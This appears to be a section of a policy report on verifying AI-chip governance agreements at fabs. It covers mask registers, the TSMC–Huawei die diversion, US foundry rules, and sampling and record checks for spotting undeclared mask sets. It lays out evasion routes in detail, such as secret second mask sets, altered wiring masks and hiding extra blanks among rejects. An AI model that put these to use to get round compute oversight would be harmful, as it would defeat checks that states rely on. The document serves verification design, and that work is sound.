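Cheating with a direct writer would be attractive because there would be no altered mask to find. The scanner logs, mask counts and plate inspections would all be in order. Inspectors would have to find the direct writer, notice that wafers had made an extra stop, or examine finished chips. An agreement should therefore require factories to declare every machine that can write patterns directly on wafers, including research machines, and either keep them away from accelerator production or let the verifier monitor them.

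## Earlier mask registers, trusted mask shops and the Huawei dies made at TSMC

The United States has kept a register of chip layouts since the 1980s and has accredited mask shops for military chips since the 2000s. In 2025 it began requiring foundries to vet orders for advanced chips, after dies made by TSMC ended up in Huawei's accelerators. These schemes are among the closest precedents for mask controls, although nobody designed them to check on a rival's factory.

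### A register for owners who fear copying

The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 lets the owner of a chip layout register it with the US Copyright Office. American chipmakers wanted the law because a competitor could photograph a chip layer by layer and copy the layout for a small part of what it had cost to design. The Act calls the protected layout a "mask work" and defines it as a series of related images representing the pattern in the chip's layers. The name is slightly misleading because the register has no entries for the masks themselves, so it doesn't show how many exist or who holds them. If a factory uses four masks to print one layer, for example, the owner still registers only one pattern for that layer.

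Under the Copyright Office's regulations, an owner who has already sold the chip deposits four samples of it, along with drawings, plots or photographs of each layer. The samples may be faulty if taking them apart would still reveal the layout. The pictures must be at least 20 times the size of the chip and large enough to show the basic circuit design. That was practical in 1984, but today a 26 by 33 millimetre die enlarged 20 times would fill a sheet of 52 by 66 centimetres, and a line 40 nanometres wide would still be less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. The four samples would be more useful to a verifier, because a laboratory could photograph them in detail and compare later chips with the photographs.

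For a chip already on sale, owners may keep up to two layers in every five secret. Instead of full pictures of those layers, they deposit either a printout of the design data on microfilm or pictures with the sensitive parts blacked out, as long as more of the layer is visible than hidden. This is reasonable for an ownership claim, because the remaining layers are enough to identify the design, but it would work poorly for verifying a governance feature, because the owner could withhold the wiring layers that connect the feature.

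The Copyright Office checks the application and the deposit, but it does not send inspectors to factories or compare the filings with what the factories print. Registration gives the owner ten years of exclusive rights, which the owner has to enforce by suing. A factory that prints an altered version of a chip with the owner's consent does not violate the Act, so a register of this kind would not stop a designer and a factory that both wanted to remove the governance feature.

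Chipmakers make little use of the register, and lawsuits are rare. Copying a whole layout has probably become less attractive because a modern layout suits only one factory's process. The two best-known appeal rulings are *Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices* (1992), over the layout of a memory cell, and *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), over the arrangement of groups of transistors. In both cases the owner won without showing that the chips were identical, because copying an important part of the layout was enough. A register that holds only hashes could not be used to show partial copying.

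The Act allows anyone to reproduce a registered layout to analyse it, so an American laboratory inspecting a chip could photograph it layer by layer without infringing the owner's rights in the mask work.

### Accrediting mask shops for military chips

The US Department of Defense worries that someone could steal or alter the design of a military chip while a commercial company is making it. In February 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department, warned that chip production was moving abroad. It argued that a chip can't be made trustworthy after fabrication, because the department could not rely on electrical tests or reverse engineering to find a deliberate change. That argument is weaker now because Puschner and colleagues have since used imaging to find most of the deliberate changes in their test chips. But imaging is slow, so controlling production still makes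 sense.

The department had started its Trusted Foundry programme in 2004. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, runs it and accredits suppliers for separate steps, including design, mask making, wafer production, packaging and testing. A trusted supplier has to maintain a chain of custody, prevent tampering, and protect the chips from reverse engineering. Mask shops need separate accreditation because even a trustworthy factory will print whatever is on the mask, including any changes made to it before delivery.

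Accreditation depends heavily on vetting people and buildings. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), from a working group of the National Defense Industrial Association, explains that the programme relies on American arms export rules or on the controls for secret information. For the main category of manufacturing, a plant essentially needs clearance for secret work, which excludes most foreign factories. Department policy requires critical military systems to use accredited suppliers for any chip made specially for them.

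The programme's main drawback has been limited access to modern technology. The government buys a very small share of the world's chips, so a leading foundry has little reason to reorganise itself around security clearances. During the programme's first ten years, only IBM offered processes finer than 90 nm. IBM then sold its chip division to GlobalFoundries, and the department had to negotiate to keep its access. By 2017 the finest process in the programme was 32 nm, at GlobalFoundries, and no other accredited supplier went below 90 nm. Commercial factories were already at 16 and 14 nm. NDIA's working group expected the department to waive its own rule more and more often.

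The group therefore looked for ways to use commercial factories. One arrangement pairs a commercial factory with an independent trusted mask shop, but the group still sees "residual vulnerabilities" in this arrangement. The mask shop can vouch only for the masks it delivers, not for how the factory uses them.

Another option is split fabrication, in which one factory makes the transistors and a second adds the wiring, so that neither has the whole mask set. Rival states might adapt this by letting a factory in a neutral country hold the masks for the wiring that connects the governance feature. The neutral factory would also have a count of the wafers it finished. However, a state could cheat by finishing some wafers at home with its own masks, and the upper wiring layers are the easiest to print.

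NDIA's group also considered equivalence checking, or comparing the finished chip with the file that the designer sent to the factory. It concluded that no single method suits every chip and recommended three levels of trust, depending on how much harm a compromised chip could do and how serious the threat is. It also recommended that each chip have a trust plan, which the department would review.

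Since about 2020 the department has moved in this direction under the name "quantifiable assurance", which means collecting evidence about each chip during design, manufacture and testing, and using it to judge the risk. This should let the military use commercial factories that would never qualify for the older accreditation.

Rivals could copy the newer approach more easily than the older one. Under the Trusted Foundry programme, the inspector and the supplier are on the same side, and the inspector can refuse clearance to anyone who seems unreliable. China would be unlikely to let American officials vet the staff of SMIC's mask shop, and the United States would not rely on China's own vetting. Both countries could examine measurements of a mask or pictures of a chip, but they would still have to agree on who takes the measurements, because much of the Pentagon's evidence comes from the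 manufacturer.

### How Huawei's design reached TSMC

Since 2020, American rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, the die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments.

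TechSpot reports that, according to Reuters' sources, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them on to TSMC. According to PhoneArena, Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and Huawei said that TSMC had made no chips for it since the 2020 rules took effect. On 11 November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced chips made on 7 nm or finer processes to China, and in January 2025 it blacklisted Sophgo.

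The quantities are estimates. The House Select Committee on China (2026) says in a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, that Huawei obtained millions of dies through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024, and cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of roughly $500 million worth of wafers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee* reports that TSMC apparently made enough silicon for around a million dual-die processors, or about two million dies.

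A wafer holds about 80 dies of this size (665 square millimetres), so two million dies would take at least 25,000 wafers. Chen's estimates of mask life suggest that a single mask set could have printed them all. TSMC makes most of its advanced masks itself, so the whole diversion probably depended on fewer than 100 masks that TSMC held.

The dies stayed in use long after the shipments stopped. In October 2025, a year after the first discovery, TechInsights found that TSMC had also made critical components of the newer Ascend 910C, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (December 2025).

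The US government has investigated TSMC, but the case appears to have no public resolution as of late 2026. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, from Tom's Hardware, explains that the penalty can be up to twice the value of the unauthorised transactions, which fits the estimate that they were worth $500 million. The penalty could also be much lower, as when Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for selling Huawei hard drives worth $1.1 billion. Moolenaar's letter of August 2026 still calls TSMC's penalty "potential".

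### What a register would have caught

TSMC had the layout file, the mask data and the masks, which is everything a verifier could request. Whether a register would have exposed the order depends on what someone did with them.

A register of hashes would not have revealed the deception, which concerned who had designed the chip and who would receive it. If Reuters' sources are right, Sophgo would have registered Huawei's layout as its own. TSMC would have made the masks from that layout, and every plate would have passed inspection because the masks matched the design Sophgo had ordered.

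A review of the layout before approval would have had a better chance of catching the Huawei dies. The reviewers would have seen an unusually large die with circuits for matrix multiplication, and would probably have recognised an AI accelerator. This alone might not have seemed suspicious, because Sophgo sold AI chips too. But if an agreement had required accelerators to include a governance feature, the reviewers would have rejected any design without one, even if they did not know that Huawei was involved.

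TSMC might also have recognised Huawei's work by comparing the layout with those of Huawei's older chips. It had made chips for Huawei until 2020, and engineers often reuse blocks of circuitry from one design to the next. TSMC would have had to search for similar patterns, as in the mask-work lawsuits. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the US agency responsible for export controls, says that contracts could prohibit foundries from analysing confidential information such as a design file.

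A register would have been most useful after the discovery. Investigators could have compared TechInsights' pictures with the registered layouts to find the order, then used the scanner logs to count the wafers printed with that mask set. They would then have known the number of dies much more precisely than "millions".

The case differs from the main problem of this report because TSMC was apparently deceived and reported the match itself. A factory secretly using a second mask set would have tried to prevent the discovery. The case is still somewhat encouraging, because an outside laboratory needed only one finished processor to expose a run of millions. The laboratory could get that processor because Huawei sold them. A state keeping undeclared accelerators in a guarded data centre would give laboratories fewer opportunities to obtain one. Even with the chips on the market, the discovery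 came only in the year after shipments began.

### The foundry due diligence rule

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop foundries from relying on what customers tell them about their chips. It covers logic chips made on 16/14 nm or finer processes, and any logic chip whose transistors are not flat. When a foundry or packaging company exports one, it must presume that the chip is a restricted accelerator for data centres unless it can show otherwise in one of three ways:

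- The designer is approved or authorised. The bureau initially approved 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. Authorised designers are companies from Taiwan or certain allied countries that agree to provide information about themselves and their chips.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
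- One of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

The rule estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. TSMC's 7 nm process typically fits about 90 million per square millimetre, so a die of around 330 square millimetres reaches 30 billion. The die that TSMC made for Sophgo would count as about 60 billion. Because the estimate depends on area, leaving part of a die empty would not lower it.

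The bureau chose these measures because a foundry can verify them. It notes that a foundry has difficulty judging a chip's performance from its design file but immediately knows which process it used. An earlier warning sign, from 2023, applied to products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The bureau found that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limits, and that a customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company combine them into a more powerful product.

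A mask register could support the same calculation without revealing any circuits. The outline of the die on a plate, adjusted for the scanner's reduction, gives the die's area. An inspector who knew the area and the process could tell that a mask set was for a very large chip, even if the customer had described it differently.

For authorised designers, the foundry must also complete a questionnaire about the customer and report the products and quantities to the bureau every quarter. The bureau gave foundries this duty because few foundries can make such chips. It expected the rule to add 375 licence applications a year, so the administrative burden seems modest.

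### A rule with an uncertain legal basis

The foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that regulation. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this had left the foundry rule without the requirement that made it effective. A foundry might still have to presume that a chip was a restricted accelerator, but might no longer need a licence to export it.

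Nobody has shown that foundries took advantage of this. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had continued to follow the rule. He also asked the bureau to confirm that the rule was still in force. According to Warren, the bureau's May and June 2026 guidance did not confirm this.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the system with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement. It requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It also restores earlier requirements for China and other countries of concern, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting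 GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The foundry presumption remains, but there are fewer ways around it. According to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the two attestation routes are now closed to designers that are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China, Russia, other countries of concern or the five newly listed countries. These designers can now use only the route for approved or authorised designers. The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from using front companies in Southeast Asia to order dies that stay below the transistor limit.

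### Checking customers and checking masks

The foundry rule and a mask register would catch different kinds of deception:

| Deception | Foundry rule | Mask register with layout review and plate inspection |
|---|---|---|
| A front company orders an accelerator for a banned company | Likely to catch it, if the customer checks are good | Would miss it, unless reviewers recognise the design |
| A customer calls a large accelerator something else | Die area and process raise the alarm | Reviewers would probably recognise the accelerator |
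| A customer splits an accelerator into several small dies | Caught if an honest packager counts all the dies | Reviewers might see that the dies belong together |
| A designer and factory leave out the governance feature | Not covered | Caught in the layout, or on the altered plates if inspectors find them |
| A factory's owner prints chips with an undeclared mask set | Not covered | Not caught by the register itself |

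The rule covers the route Huawei apparently used, but it works only if the foundry is honest. TSMC has strong reasons to comply, because it depends on American technology and faces a large penalty. SMIC, which probably makes its own masks for advanced chips, is already under American restrictions and has much less to lose. It would have no reason to send the bureau accurate reports about Huawei's orders.

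The quarterly reports could still start a mask register at foundries that already cooperate. Besides the product name and the quantity, a foundry could report the die area, the process and the serial numbers of the masks. The bureau could then check whether the reported number of chips was plausible given how often the factory had used those masks. TSMC would have to provide little new information, but its customers might have to change their contracts to allow it.

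## Whether an undeclared second mask set could be detected

The foundry rule will not reveal a second mask set that a factory's owner has secretly ordered, but a verifier can look for one by examining chips or by watching for the work of making and using the extra masks. It is easy to calculate how many chips to examine, but harder to make sure that the pool the verifier samples from includes chips printed with the second set.

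### How many dies to examine

Let f be the fraction of dies that the factory printed with the second set, and let s be the probability that a laboratory recognises such a die when it images one. A random die then exposes the cheating with probability fs and fails to do so with probability 1 − fs. If the results for different dies are independent, all n dies in a sample fail with probability (1 − fs)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

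P = 1 − (1 − fs)<sup>n</sup>

To reach a chosen confidence C, the verifier needs

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − fs)

At 95% confidence, n is roughly 3 divided by fs:

| Share of dies from the second set (f) | Dies needed if s = 1 | Dies needed if s = 0.5 | Dies needed if s = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

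Plant health inspectors use the same formula to decide how much of a shipment to check for pests. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) gives the same sample sizes, and advises inspectors not to assume that they will recognise every infested item. The total number of dies hardly affects the sample size needed once it is large, so a sample of 299 is enough to find a 1% share among either 60,000 dies or 6 million.

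For a complete second set, s should usually be close to 1. A different design, or a chip with a large block missing, would look wrong over a wide area, and an infrared image might reveal it. A second set that prints a decoy of the governance feature is an exception, because the decoy would be about as hard to recognise as a small alteration.

For a replaced mask, s depends on whether the laboratory looks at the right layer. Puschner and colleagues found 37 of 40 changes, but only in the bottom layer of the chip. Even in that layer, some changes may be nearly invisible. Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for a small processor by swapping cells that look the same in images of that layer.

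The formula also assumes that the laboratory's misses are independent. That is reasonable for misses caused by dust on a sample, but every die from an altered mask has the same alteration, so a method that cannot detect it on one die will not detect it on any. Suppose there is an even chance that the method cannot detect this kind of change at all, and that it otherwise always works. With f = 5%, examining 119 dies would then give a 50% chance of detection instead of 95%, and examining more dies would not help. The laboratory would have to image other layers or use another method.

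One way to measure s is to slip altered chips into the sample and see how many the laboratory finds. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from a cryptography workshop, suggests this as a defence against lazy inspectors. But the manufacturer would have to make the altered chips, and would then know which alterations the test covered.

### Choosing what share matters

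The parties also have to decide how small a violation they need to catch. Nuclear inspectors define this threshold as a quantity rather than a percentage. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers the probability of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a significant quantity of nuclear material.

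Baker does the same for AI chips, assuming that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. With 2.5 billion chips in the world to sample from, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90% chance of detection.

Sampling at the factory requires examining far fewer dies. The example factory from the discussion of mask records prints 10,000 wafers a month with 60 dies each, or 7.2 million dies a year. If 100,000 of those dies came from a second mask set, inspectors would need to examine 215 dies a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If 10,000 did, inspectors would need to examine 2,156. Both figures assume s = 1.

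A laboratory could examine that many dies if it only had to look at the governance feature. Imaging the transistors in a million-transistor feature might take an hour and a half per die, so one microscope could cover 299 dies in about 19 days, plus preparation time. Searching the whole bottom layer of 59 accelerator dies would take one microscope more than 200 years, even at the speed researchers achieved on a 28 nm chip.

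Most of this work would destroy the dies. Fonseca and colleagues write that the chip industry has no great in-house options for fast, non-destructive imaging at resolutions finer than 500 nanometres. It would therefore be cheaper to take dies before the factory packages them with expensive memory.

### Every wafer has to be in the pool

The formula applies only to the dies from which inspectors draw the sample. Suppose the example factory declares 10,000 wafers in a month and prints another 1,000 with a complete second mask set. The hidden wafers are 9.1% of the total, so a random sample of 32 dies from all 11,000 wafers would have a 95% chance of including one from a hidden wafer. If inspectors sample only the declared wafers, f is zero, and even cutting up every declared die would not reveal the second set.

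Sampling can detect a replaced mask if the factory uses it on declared wafers. If 1,000 of the 10,000 declared wafers had an altered layer, sampling 29 dies would be enough at s = 1, or 59 at s = 0.5. But the factory could also keep those wafers out of the declared output, and sampling would then miss them, as it would miss wafers made with a complete second set.

The verifier therefore has to choose the sample before the factory can remove any wafers. It could also count bare wafers as they enter the factory and account for each one until it leaves as chips or scrap. To make undeclared chips, a factory that could not bring in 1,000 extra wafers unnoticed would have to use wafers from the declared supply, and the dies on them would be in the pool the verifier samples from. The count would not reveal what the factory had printed.

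Slow chip production makes an undeclared second mask set easier to detect. *EUV Mask Technology and Economics*, a presentation by Kasprowicz, an engineer at Photronics, puts the production time for a typical 14 nm chip with 66 masks at about 90 days. An accelerator with 80 masks would probably take longer. A factory that started 1,000 hidden wafers every month would therefore have at least 3,000 unfinished ones on site at any time, or about 120 carriers of 25 wafers. If inspectors could open any carrier in the building, choosing 32 at random would give them a 95% chance of picking at least one that held hidden wafers.

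Inspectors would also have to recognise the carrier. A carrier missing from the factory's list would be suspicious. If the factory had listed it as holding phone chips, an inspector could check the size of the dies, since a wafer holds about 60 large accelerator dies but several hundred phone chips. This check would not work if the factory also made other products with very large dies.

Finished chips are a worse pool to sample from. Baker suggests requiring storage sites and data centres to hold chips for a minimum time, so that operators cannot always claim to have just shipped the ones an inspector asks to see. A similar rule for chips leaving the factory would give inspectors time to choose dies from each lot. It would not help with wafers that left by another route or chips already in a secret data centre.

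The factory must not be able to predict or influence the choice either. The workshop notes propose registering every chip in a batch, then using a public source of random numbers to select chips for analysis. The same method would work for wafers if inspectors first checked the register against a physical count.

### A separate mask for part of a batch

Finding a few good dies does not show that the whole batch is good. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) warn in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* that a foundry might use a separate mask for only some of the chips in a batch if the gain is worth the price of the mask. Their example is a batch of at least 100 bank card chips, a few of which contain a malicious circuit. If two chips in 100 were altered and a laboratory cut up five, it would have only a 10% chance of finding an altered one. Even with five bad items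 in 100, the International Plant Protection Convention's table shows that an inspector would have to check 45 to be 95% confident of finding at least one.

Accelerator runs are large enough to spare a few hundred dies for examination, but altered dies would be clustered by wafer, and usually by lot, because the scanner uses the same mask for a given layer on every die on a wafer and usually on every wafer in a lot. If a factory used an altered mask on 1% of its wafers, a laboratory that examined all 60 dies on each of five random wafers would have only a 5% chance of finding an altered die. If it instead examined one die from each of 300 random wafers, the chance would be 95%.

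The International Plant Protection Convention recommends stratified sampling for clustered pests, which means dividing a shipment into parts and sampling each one. A factory's output divides naturally into lots. The example factory finishes 400 lots a month, so inspectors could take one random die from each. If the factory had used the altered mask on four whole lots, the sample would be certain to include dies from all four. If it had instead used the mask on one wafer in each of 100 lots, which would require changing masks partway through each of those lots, the sample would still have a 98% chance of including an altered die.

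Sampling needs to continue all year for the same reason. A factory that knew inspectors took dies only in March could use the altered mask in April. It could also use the altered mask for only a few days, so an annual average would hide a week in which a large share of dies came from that mask.

Ashok and colleagues wanted to avoid sampling by testing every chip without destroying it. They placed a diamond sensor on a running chip to map the magnetic fields from its currents, and software sorted the maps into groups. The method could detect a malicious circuit whose trigger made up as little as 0.5% of the logic. Mapping an area about 4 millimetres across takes one to five minutes, so an 850-square-millimetre die would take one to five hours.

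The experiment falls well short of a test for second mask sets. It compared configurations of a programmable chip with and without the added circuits, rather than chips printed with different masks, and the researchers had to open the package. A governance feature of a million transistors would be about 0.001% of the transistors in a large accelerator. The researchers also excluded changes that only reroute a few wires, and a replaced wiring mask might disable the feature that way.

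### The traces of making extra plates

Making the masks also takes materials, machine time and money. A set of 80 masks is a reasonable example, though an accelerator may need more. NVIDIA says its H100 needs 89, according to 3DTested's *New chip crunch looming*.

Mask shops spoil some blanks, so a set takes more blanks than it has masks. Semiconductor Packaging News (2018) reported an overall yield of nearly 94% in the eBeam Initiative's 2018 survey, so 80 good masks would take about 85 blanks. Data preparation took 19 hours for processes of 11 to 15 nm. That work leaves computer records, but the factory could do it on computers that inspectors did not know about.

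Writing the masks takes longer than any other step. At the 2020 average for multi-beam writers, all 80 masks would take 971 hours, or about 300 if a faster laser machine wrote the 60 coarser ones. EUV masks take longer. Samsung put the time at 14 to 18 hours each, according to *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development* (Peters and Stolberg, 2023).

In Kasprowicz's presentation, the price of a 7 nm mask depends on the scanner that will use it. An EUV mask costs $500,000. A mask for an immersion scanner, which prints fine lines through a film of water, costs $165,000, and one for an ordinary "dry" scanner costs $65,000. If a set had 50 immersion masks, 30 dry masks and no EUV masks, it would cost about $10.2 million, close to the figure AMD's technology chief gave in 2016.

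| Trace | Complete set of 80 | One replaced mask |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blanks | About 85 | 1 or 2 |
| Writing time | 300–970 hours | 1–18 hours |
| Inspection time | 70–400 hours | 1–5 hours |
| Price | About $10 million | $65,000–500,000 |
| Share of yearly output at a 15,000-mask line | 0.5% | 0.007% |

The complete set is a substantial job, but a busy shop could hide the extra blanks among its rejects. At a yield of 94%, a line that makes 15,000 good masks a year rejects about 960 plates. If the shop reported the 85 extra blanks as rejects, its yield would appear to fall from 94% to 93.5%. Yields can change by much more than that without any concealment. The yield for EUV masks was 72% in the 2018 survey and 91% in the 2020 survey, which TMCnet (2020) reported.

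One replaced mask would not show up in any of these totals. The shop could describe it as a remake of a defective mask, and a line of that size makes about 18 such remakes a week. Replacing a mask for a coarse upper wiring layer could cost as little as $65,000, less than four Huawei Ascend 950DT accelerators at the price Epoch AI assumes.

Meters on the mask writers would be more useful than yearly totals. IMS had 50 multi-beam writers in the field by mid-2023, according to Peters and Stolberg, so monitoring each one would have been practical. If the verifier's own meter recorded 300 hours of writing that matched no declared job, the shop would have to explain it. Inspectors might be able to detect a single undeclared mask from the meter records, unless the shop wrote the altered pattern under the name of a declared job. To detect that, they would have to compare the finished plate with the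 registered mask data.

None of these traces would appear if the masks already existed when monitoring began. This is a particular problem for an agreement that adds a governance feature to an accelerator already in production, because the factory would own a complete, legally made mask set for the version without the feature. The parties would need to declare all existing accelerator masks at the start and have inspectors witness the destruction of the old ones. Even then, they could not be sure that the factory had declared every copy.

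### Which signals survive a dishonest operator

The next table compares the signals a verifier could use. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence about mask shops, factory records and chip imaging.

| Signal | Complete second set | One replaced mask | Whose cooperation it needs | Reliable if the operator is dishonest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank deliveries | Weak, because 85 plates look like normal rejects | Almost none | Blank suppliers | Partly; stockpiled, reused or domestic blanks escape the count |
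| Writer logs | Moderate, with 300 or more hours to explain | Weak, because it looks like a remake | Mask shop | Only if the verifier controls the meter |
| Scanner logs | Strong if they include every pass | Weak if the plate has a copied code | Factory | The verifier's own wafer counters would be, for a complete set |
| Mask-store inspection | Weak if the plates are stored elsewhere | Moderate, if inspectors compare patterns without warning | Factory | Partly; the operator can hide plates between visits |
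| Wafer sampling | Strong if all wafers are in the pool, otherwise useless | Moderate to strong if the laboratory checks the altered layer | Factory, for access to the wafers | Yes, if the verifier controls the pool, selection and imaging |
| Insiders | Moderate, because many people are involved | Weak to moderate, because few need to know | The insider | Yes, but the state may intimidate them |

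Every physical check requires some cooperation, because the operator can refuse to let inspectors in. The other parties would notice a refusal, so false cooperation is the greater danger, especially for written records. TSMC's *Mask Services* describes a single computer system that links its mask services with its factories. Such a system makes honest records easy to reconcile, but a dishonest operator could also use it to falsify the mask shop's records and the factory's together.

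The best combination of checks for detecting a complete second set is probably an independent count of wafers and scanner passes and random sampling from all wafers. The count makes it hard to print extra wafers, and the sampling makes it hard to substitute them for declared ones, so a cheat would have to defeat both checks at the same factory.

Counts do little to detect a replaced mask used on declared wafers, because the number of passes stays the same. Inspectors would need to compare masks with the register at random times and examine dies around the governance feature, including the wiring that connects it to the rest of the chip. They could easily miss an alteration elsewhere on the die.

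Insiders might expose a second mask set or a replaced mask. A complete second set needs its own layout, dozens of masks and months of production, so perhaps 100 people would see something odd. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63%. If only five people knew about a replaced mask, that chance would be 5%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and colleagues who face the same threats from their government would not decide independently. In an automated factory, many workers might handle the wafers without knowing anything was wrong.

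Nuclear inspections give some reason to take tips seriously. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigation began. The IAEA's own routine processes were not the main reason in any of the four. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that regulations and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect a secret chip supply chain. A second mask set in a declared factory would be easier to hide than a secret supply chain, because the building, machines and most of the staff would already be there for a legitimate purpose.

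A tip is much more useful if inspectors can act on it quickly. Under the proposal in the workshop notes, whistleblowers could name particular chips for analysis after paying a deposit, which would discourage false reports. An employee who knew only a lot number could lead inspectors to the right wafers without smuggling out a mask or a design file.

### Honest copies and revisions

Most unfamiliar masks in a factory would have a legitimate purpose. Suppose a factory makes ten accelerator designs, each with 80 masks, and keeps two copies of every mask, for a total of 1,600 plates. If it replaced a tenth of them each year because of wear, it would add 160 plates. If each design also had one revision a year that changed five masks, two copies of each changed mask would add another 100. A single altered mask would be one of about 260 new plates that year.

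A new plate is therefore very weak evidence of cheating. If the agreement required the factory to register each plate before using it, a plate used before registration would be better evidence. Honest staff would sometimes forget, but if they registered 1% of new plates late, inspectors would have a manageable two or three cases a year to investigate.

Exact copies should cause few problems once inspectors have compared them with the registered mask data. Factories need spare copies while other masks are being cleaned, so an agreement that banned copies would interrupt legitimate production for little benefit.

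Revisions take more work to check because the pattern has changed. NVIDIA said its Blackwell mask change did not alter the chip's function, and a verifier would have to check claims like this. Reviewers could extract the circuits from the old and new layouts and compare them, paying most attention to the governance feature and its connections.

The review would have to be quick. Photronics' technology chief told Semiconductor Engineering that many customers now worry more about delivery time than about price. If the designer submitted the change when ordering the masks, reviewers could examine it during the roughly 11 days it takes to make advanced masks, without delaying production.

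A mask revision also complicates sampling for a while. Wafers spend about three months in the factory, so some will have the old version of a layer long after the factory has started using the new one. Inspectors would need to compare each die with the version registered for its lot. Otherwise they might mistake a legitimate revision for a second mask set.

Laboratory errors would cause false alarms too. If the laboratory wrongly flagged 1% of good dies, a sample of 299 would produce about three false alarms even at an honest factory. Testing a second die from the same wafer after each alarm would cut the expected number to about 0.03, if the errors were random.

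The neighbouring dies would also help settle disputes. One question in the workshop notes is how anyone can confirm a laboratory's finding after the analysis has destroyed the chip. Inspectors could take three dies from each selected wafer, send one to the laboratory, and seal the other two in the presence of the factory's staff. If the laboratory reported an altered circuit, the accused state could have a laboratory it trusted examine one sealed die, and a neutral laboratory could examine the other.
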